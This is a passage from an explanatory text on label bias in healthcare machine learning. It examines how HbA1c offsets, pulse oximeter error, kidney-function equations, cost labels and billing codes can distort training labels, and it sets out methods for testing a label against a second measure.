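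*Effect of ethnicity on HbA1c levels in individuals without diabetes* (Cavagnolli, Pimentel and colleagues, 2017) combined 12 studies of 49,238 people. Compared with White participants, average HbA1c was 0.26 percentage points higher in Black participants (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.33), 0.24 higher in Asian participants (0.16 to 0.33) and 0.08 higher in Latino participants (0.06 to 0.10). The results for Black and Asian participants varied widely between studies, and Cavagnolli and colleagues could not explain why.

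People without diabetes can still have different glucose levels. In one of the British studies, participants of Indian origin had higher glucose as well as higher HbA1c. Other studies in the analysis come closer to comparing groups at equal glucose. In CARDIA, a long-running study of adults in four US cities, the HbA1c gap between Black and White participants stayed about the same after adjusting for fasting glucose and for glucose two hours after a sugary drink. In a study in Memphis, Black participants had higher HbA1c than White participants even though their glucose was lower on both tests.

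The gap may be larger among people closer to diabetes. *The Sickle Effect* (Gordon, Hussain and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 3,189 people with impaired glucose tolerance, a state between normal glucose and diabetes. After adjustment for characteristics related to HbA1c, average HbA1c was 6.18% for Black participants and 5.78% for White participants, a difference of 0.40 percentage points.

Nobody has established why HbA1c is higher in one group than in another at the same average blood glucose. Red cells might live longer in one group, which would give their haemoglobin more time to pick up glucose. Haemoglobin might also bind glucose more readily in some people, or their red cells might contain more glucose than their plasma level would suggest. Any of these would make HbA1c overstate a person's average blood glucose and bias a label based on it.

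The remaining possibility is that average glucose does differ between the groups and the glucose tests don't detect it. Fasting and two-hour tests measure glucose at two moments on one morning, while HbA1c reflects glucose over months, including after meals. If this is the whole explanation, HbA1c is the more accurate measure and has no group offset.

Evidence on complications hasn't resolved this. Two of the US studies that Cavagnolli and colleagues included, one on kidney disease and blood vessel damage and the other on retinal damage, found that HbA1c had the same association with complications in Black and White participants. We would expect this if the extra HbA1c reflected real glucose, but it could also happen if HbA1c were 0.26 points too high in everyone in one group. Risk could still rise equally steeply with HbA1c in both groups, and only the level of risk at a given value would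 differ.

### Sickle cell trait and differences within a racial group

People with sickle cell trait have one copy of the gene variant that causes sickle cell disease in people with two copies. About 100 million people have the trait, most of them of African ancestry, and many don't know it. Gordon and colleagues found 11 studies of the trait's effect on HbA1c that used laboratory methods the variant doesn't interfere with. Five found lower HbA1c in carriers, three found no difference, one found higher values, and two had mixed results. One of the first five, a study of 3,569 Black adults without diabetes by Echouffo-Tcheugui and colleagues, found that HbA1c averaged 0.23 points lower in carriers.

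A shorter red-cell lifespan would explain lower values, but the evidence for it is weak. The largest of six studies, with 30 carriers, found shorter red-cell survival. The other five, with two to six carriers each, found normal survival.

If the trait does lower HbA1c, it cannot explain the higher average among Black participants, and a single correction for race would be wrong for many people. Subtracting 0.26 points from every Black patient's result would move carriers, whose values may already be too low, further below the threshold for diabetes.

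The direction of the error may also depend on where a person's family comes from. In *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States*, Khosla, Bhat and colleagues (2021) reviewed 12 studies and found that HbA1c tended to overdiagnose diabetes or prediabetes in African Americans. For example, it classified 3.5% of 408 African Americans with normal glucose as diabetic. In African immigrants and Haitian Americans, it tended to miss cases that other tests found.

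The evidence on missed cases is thinner, consisting of four studies from a single research project on African immigrants and one study of 128 Haitian Americans. Cavagnolli and colleagues note that the 6.5% threshold has low sensitivity in general, so missed cases in one group do not prove that its HbA1c runs low. Still, a dataset that records all these patients as "Black" could show an average offset that fits few of them, or no offset if errors in opposite directions cancel out.

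### Looking for device error

The same sample can give different results on different machines. Gordon and colleagues list two HbA1c analysers that read too high in people with the sickle cell variant, and an older version of a third that reads too low. A developer who knows which analyser produced each result can exclude results from those machines or check them separately.

Pulse oximeters are harder to deal with because the problem affects a whole class of devices. Melanin absorbs some of the light they use to estimate blood oxygen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges in a press release that current evidence suggests their accuracy differs between people with lighter and darker skin.

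This matters for labels that depend on oxygen readings, such as the severity of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly weakens or stops during sleep. Sleep laboratories often count a breathing disturbance only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. In two large cohorts, Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, compared this method with measures that do not use oxygen readings (*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026).

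Researchers calculated what proportion of the breathing disturbances detected by airflow sensors came with an oxygen drop of at least 4%. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. Severity scores based on heart rate showed no comparable difference.

Suppose a clinic treats everyone with at least 15 counted breathing disturbances an hour. If a White patient has a count of 18, a Black patient with the same airflow would on average have a count of about 14 and miss treatment.

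An oximeter that always read two points too high would not cause this undercount, because the error would cancel out when each drop is calculated. The error would have to be larger when oxygen is low than when it is normal. The study did not settle whether this happens, because its comparison measures were airflow and heart rate. The same disturbance might also cause a smaller real fall in oxygen in Black participants. However, one result suggests that the oxygen-based scores miss something important. In Black participants in both cohorts, the heart-rate measure was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based measures were not significantly associated with these outcomes.

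To measure the oximeter's error directly, a developer needs oxygen levels from arterial blood samples taken at the same time as its readings, along with a record of skin tone. Race is a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely within racial groups.

Developers cannot assume that the manufacturer has already made these checks. In 2013 the FDA recommended, but did not require, testing oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. According to the trade magazine Sleep Review, a team led by Johns Hopkins researchers later searched the FDA's published summaries of the devices it had cleared for sale. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation.

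The FDA proposed stronger recommendations in January 2025 in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, manufacturers would test more people and assess their skin tone both by eye, using a standard chart (the Monk Skin Tone scale), and with objective methods. The document is a draft marked "not for implementation", and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final version. Even a final version would not be binding, and it would not correct readings already stored in hospital records, which most developers train on.

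### Working out what the cut-off does

A small offset in a measurement can change the yes-or-no labels of many people if their values are near the cut-off. Inker and colleagues applied their equations to a national survey of US adults from 1999 to 2002 and estimated how many people would have an eGFR below 60.

| Equation | Black adults below 60 | Non-Black adults below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race term | 6.5% | 6.9% |
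| 2009 creatinine, race term dropped | 10.4% | 6.9% |
| 2021 creatinine | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 2012 cystatin C | 6.8% | 8.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | 6.3% | 6.2% |

Low kidney function appears more common, less common, or about equally common in Black adults, depending on the equation used to estimate it. A developer who sees results from only one equation could easily mistake its effect for a fact about the population. A falsely low estimate can rule out a drug that the patient could safely take, and a falsely high one can delay diagnosis or expose the patient to a drug that is unsafe for weak kidneys.

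Older people are also much more likely to fall below the cut-off. In *Diagnosis of Chronic Kidney Disease Using Retinal Imaging and Urine Dipstick Data*, Bhak, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network to detect an eGFR below 60 from eye photographs. They used the 2009 equation and records from a South Korean medical centre. Of the people aged 65 or over, 12.5% were below the cut-off, compared with 0.8% of younger people.

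Their counts show how well a model would do if its only input were whether a person was at least 65. People in that age group accounted for 56% of the positive labels and 7% of the negative ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.72 at a second institution. The network that used only photographs reached 0.90 on held-out data from the first institution and 0.77 at the second, where it did only slightly better than the age cutoff alone.

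Kidney function declines with age, so most of the difference in label rates may be real. But a model could reach a high overall AUC by recognising age, just as recognising sex was enough to predict testosterone, so a high AUC is weak evidence that the model can tell sick from healthy people of the same age. Bhak and colleagues found that a version of their model that also used urine tests, age and sex performed worse in people aged 65 or over, and they advise routine blood tests for that group.

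Leaving out borderline cases does not solve the problem. An and colleagues trained only on people with an eGFR below 60 or above 90, because labels near a cut-off are often wrong. Under this rule, the 75-year-old woman in the earlier example would count as sick, and the man with the same creatinine would be left out. The rule also lowers the average age of the healthy examples. By the 2021 creatinine equation, a 35-year-old man has an eGFR above 90 if his creatinine is below about 1.1 mg/dL, but a 75-year-old man needs a creatinine below about 0.87 mg/dL. The rule therefore excludes many older people with adequate kidney function, which makes age a better predictor of the label in the training set than it is among patients.

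For HbA1c, an offset of 0.26 points means that a threshold of 6.5% in one group corresponds to 6.24% in the other. The number of people affected depends on how many have values between the two. Khosla and colleagues report a mean of 5.8% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points for White participants in a US diabetes prevention trial. If the values follow a bell curve, about 4% of a group with that mean and standard deviation would be at or above 6.5%. In a second group with the same glucose levels but HbA1c values 0.26 points higher, the share would be about 14%. A model trained on the raw HbA1c value would learn a difference of 0.26 points, while a model trained on the diagnosis would learn that diabetes is more than three times as common in the second group.

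Real differences in diagnosis rates are harder to interpret. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Diabetes Screening and Hyperglycemia Among US Women* (Bower, Butler and colleagues, 2019) studied women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. Among Black women, 8.2% had an HbA1c of 6.5% or more without a diagnosis of diabetes, compared with 4.5% of White women. The study did not match the women on glucose, so the gap could reflect more undetected diabetes, an offset in HbA1c or both. A lack of testing does not obviously explain the gap, because among women without diagnosed diabetes, more Black than White women reported a recent screening test (77% against 67%).

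## Checking costs and billing codes before using them as labels

A laboratory value at least measures something in the patient's body. Health-care costs and diagnosis codes record contact with the health system. Before a disease appears in a billing database, the patient has to seek care (S), a clinician has to order the right test (T), someone has to make the diagnosis (D) and someone has to enter the code (C). Among people who have the disease,

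P(code) = P(S) × P(T | S) × P(D | S, T) × P(C | S, T, D)

Small differences between groups at each step compound. If sick people in one group pass each of four steps 90% of the time and those in another pass each step 85% of the time, 65.6% of the first group end up with a code, against 52.2% of the second. Someone who examined only one step would find a gap of just five points.

A group difference can enter at any step. People without transport or time off work may not see a doctor. Poorer patients receive fewer diagnostic tests for some chronic diseases (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024, *Bias in medical AI*). *Ethnic differences in healthcare utilisation and diagnosis after first presentation with breathlessness* reports that the chance of getting a diagnosis that explains the symptom differs between ethnic groups in UK general practices. The code recorded then depends on the doctor, the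 hospital's billing practice and the insurer. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe the label used in models of disease onset as a "provider–insurer transaction". Costs depend on similar steps, and also on which treatment the patient received.

### The care-management algorithm

The best-documented case is the cost label mentioned earlier. Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year.

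Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

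The researchers tested for sufficiency by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the cut-off. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse results for blood pressure, HbA1c, creatinine, cholesterol and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was higher by 5.7 mmHg and their HbA1c by 0.6 percentage points.

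HbA1c and creatinine may carry the group offsets described earlier, though an HbA1c offset of 0.26 points would explain less than half of the 0.6-point difference. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes and shares their weaknesses, but here those weaknesses probably make the gap look smaller than it is. If Black patients' illnesses go unrecorded more often, the real gap is wider than the recorded 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions.

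The algorithm predicted costs with almost no racial bias. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked the cost predictions separately for each group would have approved the model.

But patients with equal costs were not equally ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were on average $1,801 a year lower than White patients', which is an estimate of the label's group offset. The difference was $1,144 with the specific conditions held constant. Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

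Black patients had an average of 1.9 active conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients. Their care also cost more on average, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, but the extra spending fell short of their extra illness. An analyst who looked only at the average costs might have wrongly thought that a cost label favoured Black patients.

Lack of insurance cannot explain the shortfall, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest discrimination, distrust of doctors, and practical barriers such as transport and childcare. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. The hospital's data cannot show how much each cause contributes.

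"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimates how many Black patients lost out by simulating an algorithm under which Black patients were no sicker than White patients with the same score. The simulation replaced White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients identified for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The result depends on measuring need by the number of chronic conditions, and on knowing which conditions patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict.

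### Trying other labels

The same researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among patients it had not trained on. The last three columns give the share of all patients' costs or conditions that this 3% accounted for.

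| Training label | Black patients in the top 3% | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among the patients selected. Compared with those selected using total costs, these patients accounted for about a quarter less of the total spending, almost as much of the avoidable spending, and about 40% more of the chronic illness. A hospital that runs the programme to prevent emergencies would therefore lose very little by switching labels.

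Even so, 26.7% is far below 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used actual illness, while the model had to predict illness from only the previous year's claims.

Doctors' judgement did not correct for the problem with the label. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. The doctors had seen information from the patients' records as well as the scores, although practical rules about eligibility also limited whom they could enrol.

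Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national dataset of about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same problem. After accounting for risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. In an experiment, the two teams kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The manufacturer had not yet changed the product when the paper came out. The researchers were continuing to work with it, unpaid, and hoped to include the improvements in a later version.

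### When cost is the right label

Cost is a popular label for good reasons. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. It also combines every kind of illness into one number, and an insurer has it for all its members, including those who have never had a particular blood test. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

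For an insurer that wants to forecast next year's spending, cost is the target condition itself. The forecast should then include Black patients' lower spending at the same level of illness, because a model that removed this difference would get the budget wrong.

A cost forecast becomes a proxy for need once someone uses it to decide who gets care. The manufacturer could still defend its choice to predict cost, because care-management programmes exist partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore fits even the programmes' financial aim better than total cost does. It still depends on how people use care, because someone who cannot get a routine appointment may end up in an emergency room more often than an equally sick person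 who can.

### Diagnosis codes and the stroke model

A diagnosis code, like a bill, can reflect how much health care a patient uses. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. In their example, a model that predicted strokes, the statistically significant predictors included accidental injury, sinusitis and colon cancer screening. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, explain that these predictors indicate heavy use of health care and are not relevant to strokes.

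The likely reason is that the model learned from recorded strokes. Someone who sees a doctor about a blocked nose will probably also see one about a numb arm, so a stroke is more likely to be diagnosed. Someone who stays at home through a mild stroke gets no code. If 2% of both frequent and infrequent users of health care have a stroke, and doctors record 90% of the strokes in the first group and 60% in the second, the label rates are 1.8% and 1.2%. A model that predicts the label well will then rate frequent users as 50% more likely to have a stroke. Groups with poorer access to care will get scores that are too low.

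Predictors such as colon cancer screening and falls are a warning sign of label bias, but they don't prove it, because they can also be linked to stroke itself. People usually start colon cancer screening in middle age, when strokes are also becoming more common, and a fall can be the first sign of a stroke. To find out how closely a code or a bill matches the illness, a developer can ask who decided on the test, who is missing from the record and who gets paid for recording the diagnosis.

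### Who decided on the test

Strokes are useful for studying missed diagnoses because patients sent home with an untreated stroke often return to hospital soon afterwards. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, used these return visits to identify which emergency visits in Florida had really been for a stroke. Their main sample was 1.37 million visits in 2016 by adults with symptoms associated with stroke.

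Emergency departments missed 28% of strokes in Black patients and 16% in other patients. Adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and insurance did not shrink the gap. Over 90% of the gap arose during testing. Black stroke patients were 11.5 percentage points less likely to get the brain scans that the stroke protocol requires. Among patients who had adequate scans, misdiagnosis rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

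If a developer used the first-visit diagnosis as the label, it would capture 72 of every 100 strokes in Black patients and 84 of every 100 in other patients. Black patients would then have about 14% fewer positive labels than other patients with the same true risk.

Philip and Ozkaya also asked whether doctors had treated similar patients differently. They trained a model to predict the inferred strokes from the records and compared patients in the same tenth of predicted risk. Doctors tested the Black patients 24% less often. Philip and Ozkaya estimate that differences in how doctors treated comparable patients explain about 65% of the gap in testing.

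The measure of true strokes is incomplete because it relies on patients coming back. A patient who dies at home after a missed stroke, or goes to a hospital in another state, may be counted as never having had one. If this happens more often in one group, the real gap between groups differs from the reported one.

The gaps are smaller for more routine tests, and they do not all run in the same direction. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at teaching hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, matching visits on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score assigned on arrival. Before matching, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients at the Boston hospital had a complete blood count. Matching reduced that gap from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7, so differences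 in those four factors accounted for most of it.

After matching, 10.3% of White and 9.5% of Black patients in Boston had a blood culture, which detects infection in the bloodstream. In the same comparison, 17.2% of White and 19.3% of Black patients had a troponin test, which detects damage to heart muscle. The pattern in Ann Arbor was similar.

These gaps affect labels because developers often count untested patients as negative. If the same share of tests came back positive in both groups, Black patients at the Boston hospital would have about 8% fewer positive labels for bloodstream infection than matched White patients, and about 12% more for heart damage. The real differences could be smaller, because if doctors test fewer people in one group but choose the sickest, a larger share of those tests will be positive. Chang and colleagues had no independent record of who was ill, so they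 could not tell which group's testing rate was closer to correct.

### Who is missing from the record

A missing code can mean that a person is healthy, never saw a doctor, never had the test or received the diagnosis somewhere else. Cross and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns emergency beds partly by looking for past heart failure. If a patient's diagnosis is in another hospital's system, the algorithm treats the patient as if they never had heart failure. Poorer patients are more likely to have records scattered across institutions.

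Hospital readmission has a similar weakness as a label. The checklist by Wang and colleagues raised concerns about the label in all four readmission models it assessed, because returning to hospital depends on insurance, access and willingness to seek care. A patient who gets worse at home and never comes back gets the same label as one who recovers.

Some codes are so unevenly distributed across demographic groups that a developer should suspect that some patients with the condition lack the code. In English hospital data, the code for myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome, was one-fifth as common in patients from other ethnic groups as in White patients of the same sex, according to *Under‐Served Groups and Myalgic Encephalomyelitis Research Workshop*. The gap was larger than for other common diseases. In the United States, patients with the long COVID code are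 more likely than COVID patients in general to be non-Hispanic White and to come from areas with little poverty, according to *Opportunities and Challenges in Using Electronic Health Record Systems*. Neither comparison includes the true rate of illness, so some of the difference could reflect who actually has the condition.

One response is to train only on people who had the test, rather than the common approach of treating everyone without a result as having a low value. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues describe a partner organisation that wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high HbA1c. The organisation trained its model on tested patients, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores. In early results, those people were disproportionately patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods.

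The kits are important to the plan because tested patients differ from untested ones in ways the model's inputs don't record. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes this problem in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of heart emergencies, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). If a patient's ECG looks normal, a doctor may order further tests only because something else is worrying. Tested patients with normal ECGs are then sicker than untested patients with normal ECGs, and a model trained on the tested group will overestimate the risk for the rest. A developer can detect this error with results from people whom doctors did not choose to test, such as those who receive the kits, but not by checking the model on more patients whom doctors did choose.

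### Who gets paid for recording it

Even when a laboratory result points clearly to a disease, the billing code for it may be missing. *A retrospective multi-site examination of chronic kidney disease* compared outpatient laboratory results with billing data from 2021 at three US health-care organisations. Of the patients with laboratory evidence of stage 3 or 4 kidney disease, 78% had no code for it at the first organisation, 32% at the second and 66% at the third. A model trained on the codes from the first or third organisation would learn to treat most of these patients as not having kidney disease.

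The study also looked at how much money the organisations could gain from better coding. US risk-adjustment systems pay more for patients whose records list more serious conditions, so organisations paid this way have more reason to look for missing codes than those paid differently. Uneven coding can create a group offset even if every organisation treats its patients alike. If most members of one group attended the first organisation and most members of another attended the second, the share of kidney disease with a code would be closer to 22% in the first group and closer to 68% in the second.

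Payment rules can also lead clinics to enter codes that the patient's condition doesn't justify, for example when an insurer won't cover a test without a diagnosis. *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease* notes that some people have a code for the disease without meeting the diagnostic criteria, and that the code doesn't record severity.

Disadvantaged groups do not always have fewer codes. *Electronic problem list documentation of chronic kidney disease and quality of care* found that doctors had listed the disease for only one in six patients with laboratory evidence of it, but more often for men, Black patients and Hispanic patients. Doctors may have been relying on creatinine rather than eGFR, since creatinine was higher in men and Black patients at the same eGFR. This would not explain the result for Hispanic patients, whose creatinine is typically lower than that of White patients.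 Raising Black patients' scores to make up for missing codes would have made this label worse.

Comparing codes with laboratory results, separately for each group and site, can show the direction of the gap, but only among people who had the tests. At the three organisations in the billing study, between 59% and 83% of patients with an HbA1c in the diabetic range did not get the recommended kidney tests that year.

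## Testing a label against a second measure

A developer can test any proxy label against a second measure of the target condition, for example by comparing kidney disease codes with laboratory results in each group. The second measure's errors should not depend on group. The developer sorts people by their label or by a model's score, then checks whether the second measure differs between groups among people with the same label or score.

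### Running the test

A second measure should come from a different process than the label, so that whatever distorts one is unlikely to distort the other. Measured GFR does not depend on muscle the way creatinine does, and return visits to hospital reveal strokes that the first doctor missed. Two billing codes from the same clinic are a poor choice, because a patient who never goes there has neither code.

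In the earlier worked example, 20% of each group have a disease, and the diagnosis code wrongly marks more healthy people in group 2 than in group 1. Suppose the developer can find out who is really sick. Among people with the code, the share who have the disease is

group 1: 0.18 / 0.22 = 82%

group 2: 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%

An unbiased label would also produce a gap between groups if the disease were more common in one of them, so the developer should compare the labels among people with the same disease status. Here the code identifies sick people equally often in both groups, so the bias comes from false positives. This comparison requires an accurate second measure. If the measure often classifies healthy people as sick, healthy people will make up a larger share of those it marks as sick in whichever group has less disease.

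Random errors in the second measure also shrink the first gap. Suppose the developer's only second measure is a test that detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, and these rates are the same in both groups, with or without the code. Among people with the code, 67% of group 1 and 52% of group 2 would test positive. The gap falls from 22 percentage points to 15 because the errors multiply it by 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7.

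The gap also needs a confidence interval. If the developer determines the true disease status of 100 coded people in each group and finds exactly the expected shares, the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 34 points. With 25 people in each group, it runs from about −3 to 46, so there might be no gap.

For a model's score, the same comparison is a test of sufficiency. Writing h for the score, sufficiency requires

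E[Y | h, A = a] = E[Y | h] for every group a

The developer replaces Y with the second measure and compares groups within narrow bands of the score. In a wide band, one group may cluster near the top and look sicker for that reason alone. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a chi-squared test that combines the bands. For each band, the analyst calculates how many positive and negative outcomes each group would have if group made no difference, squares the difference between each actual and expected count, and divides by the expected count. A large total across the bands means the groups differ by more than chance would explain.

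When groups with equal scores have different rates of the target condition, the cause can be the model instead of the label. If a disease is more common in one group for reasons the inputs don't capture, a model that does not receive the group as an input will underestimate that group's risk even when every label is correct. Mhasawade and colleagues therefore consider the best possible model that does receive the group. They define the label as biased if equal scores from that model still correspond to different levels of the target in different groups. The label in the worked example is biased by this definition, since a score of 0.30 corresponds to a 29% chance of disease in group 1 and a 20% chance in group 2.

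### What an unbiased second measure can prove

How much the test proves depends on whether the second measure is a result of the target or a cause of it. Mhasawade and colleagues worked out what follows in each case, using the causal diagrams from their definition of label bias.

| Second measure | It differs between groups at equal scores | It does not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased result of the target | The target differs too | The target is equal only under further assumptions |
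| Unbiased cause of the target | The target differs only under further assumptions | The target is equal too |
| Biased | No conclusion without further assumptions | The target differs, under further assumptions |

Suppose a blood test's result depends only on whether a person has the disease. If people with the same score are equally likely to have the disease, they are equally likely to test positive. So if the rate of positive tests differs between groups with the same score, the rate of disease must differ too.

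Equal rates of positive tests are weaker evidence. A test that detects mild and severe cases equally often will not show that one group's cases are more severe, and a very noisy test may not show anything. Mhasawade and colleagues say that ruling out these possibilities requires assumptions about how informative the second measure is, which they leave to future work.

The inference runs the other way when the second measure is a cause of the target, as blood pressure is for strokes. If blood pressure has the same distribution in both groups at each score, and the same reading means the same risk for everyone, then both groups have the same stroke risk at each score. But a difference in blood pressure within a range that barely affects strokes would not imply a difference in risk.

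Mhasawade and colleagues checked these rules on simulated data in which they knew the target. A model trained on a biased label satisfied sufficiency for that label but not for the target or for either of two unbiased measures. The gap was larger for the less noisy measure. A model trained on the target appeared to fail when they tested it against the biased label, so a developer who chooses a biased second measure could reject a good model.

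Mhasawade and colleagues then reanalysed the care-management case, in which an algorithm trained on costs gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. They used synthetic data that the original researchers had released to imitate the hospital's records, covering 48,784 patient-years. They treated medical spending as the biased label and the number of active chronic conditions as the unbiased second measure, and trained a linear model to predict spending without using race. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions but lower costs than White patients.

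A developer who trusted the cost label would see that the model overestimates Black patients' costs, and might add race as an input to fix it. When Mhasawade and colleagues did this, average costs became equal for Black and White patients at the 55th percentile of the score, the lower of the hospital's two cut-offs, but the gap in chronic conditions grew wider. Adding race had lowered Black patients' scores relative to White patients', so a Black patient now had to be even sicker to reach the same score.

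The count of chronic conditions has the same weaknesses as diagnosis codes, but those weaknesses probably make the gap in illness look too small in both models.

### Why the labels alone are not enough

Suppose a developer knows only that 22% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have the diagnosis code. The worked example explains this by extra false positives in group 2. But the code could also make the same errors in both groups, catching 90% of sick people and marking 5% of healthy ones, while 29.4% of group 2 are sick instead of 20%:

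0.294 × 0.90 + 0.706 × 0.05 = 0.30

More inputs would not show which explanation is correct. If a patient in group 2 has a chance p of disease under the first explanation, a chance of (0.10 + 0.75p) / 0.85 under the second gives the same probability of a code. The two explanations therefore give the same probability for every label the developer could collect, even though only one of them involves label bias.

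The main limit on any test for label bias is that it needs a second measure that the developer has reason to believe is unbiased. Without one, the developer cannot tell from the data whether a label is biased or the groups really differ. Mhasawade and colleagues say that their approach needs at least one unbiased measure, and that it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased label without one.

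*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing the best of several options by a proxy score. A procedure that never verifies an outcome cannot distinguish a better option from one the proxy overrates. In a simulation of this situation, such a procedure never identified the best option.

A developer without a second measure can still calculate how much label bias would overturn a finding. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Researchers can observe only rearrests, which miss people who reoffend without being caught. Among defendants with the same COMPAS score, rearrest rates did not differ significantly between Black and white defendants (p = 0.49). But if just 20 white defendants at the eighth of the ten score levels had reoffended undetected, the same test would have found a significant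 difference in reoffending.

Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data and found that white offenders were rearrested less often than Black offenders with the same score. The difference could disappear if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had not been arrested.

Both figures are based on the distribution of undetected reoffenders that changes the result most easily, so they show what is possible, not what is likely. They also assume, for simplicity, that the police caught every Black reoffender and arrested nobody wrongly, so the count of undetected white reoffenders is best read as the excess over the number of undetected Black reoffenders. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops similar methods that also cover missing outcomes.

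Domain knowledge can narrow the range. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that differences in policing affect arrests for it much less. Arrests for violent crime are therefore a more credible second measure than arrests in general, at least for a tool meant to predict violence.

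Knowing the direction of an error helps too, even if its size is unknown, as with the count of chronic conditions.

### Methods that examine only the dataset

Several recent methods test for label bias without a second measure. They can help a developer decide where to check for bias, but they depend on assumptions that the developer may not notice.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a method that compares how hard each group's data are to learn. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The developer takes the people in one group who have a given label, trains the autoencoder on samples of increasing size and plots the reconstruction error. The developer then uses the curve to estimate how many examples the network needs, which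 AEquity reports as a base-2 logarithm. If the estimates for two groups with the same label differ, the label may apply to different kinds of people in each.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the care-management data with a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. Among patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the two groups' values differed by 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), meaning one group needed about 39% more examples than the other. When they used chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not significant (−0.04 to 0.16). With AEquity and 3% of the data, they arrived at the same label that the original researchers had preferred.

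Among low-risk patients, however, learnability differed significantly between the groups under every label, though the difference was smallest when the label was chronic conditions. Such a difference is only indirect evidence of label bias, because an illness may take more varied forms in one group even if every label is correct. The test could also miss a biased label that selected sicker people from one group but left both groups equally easy to compress.

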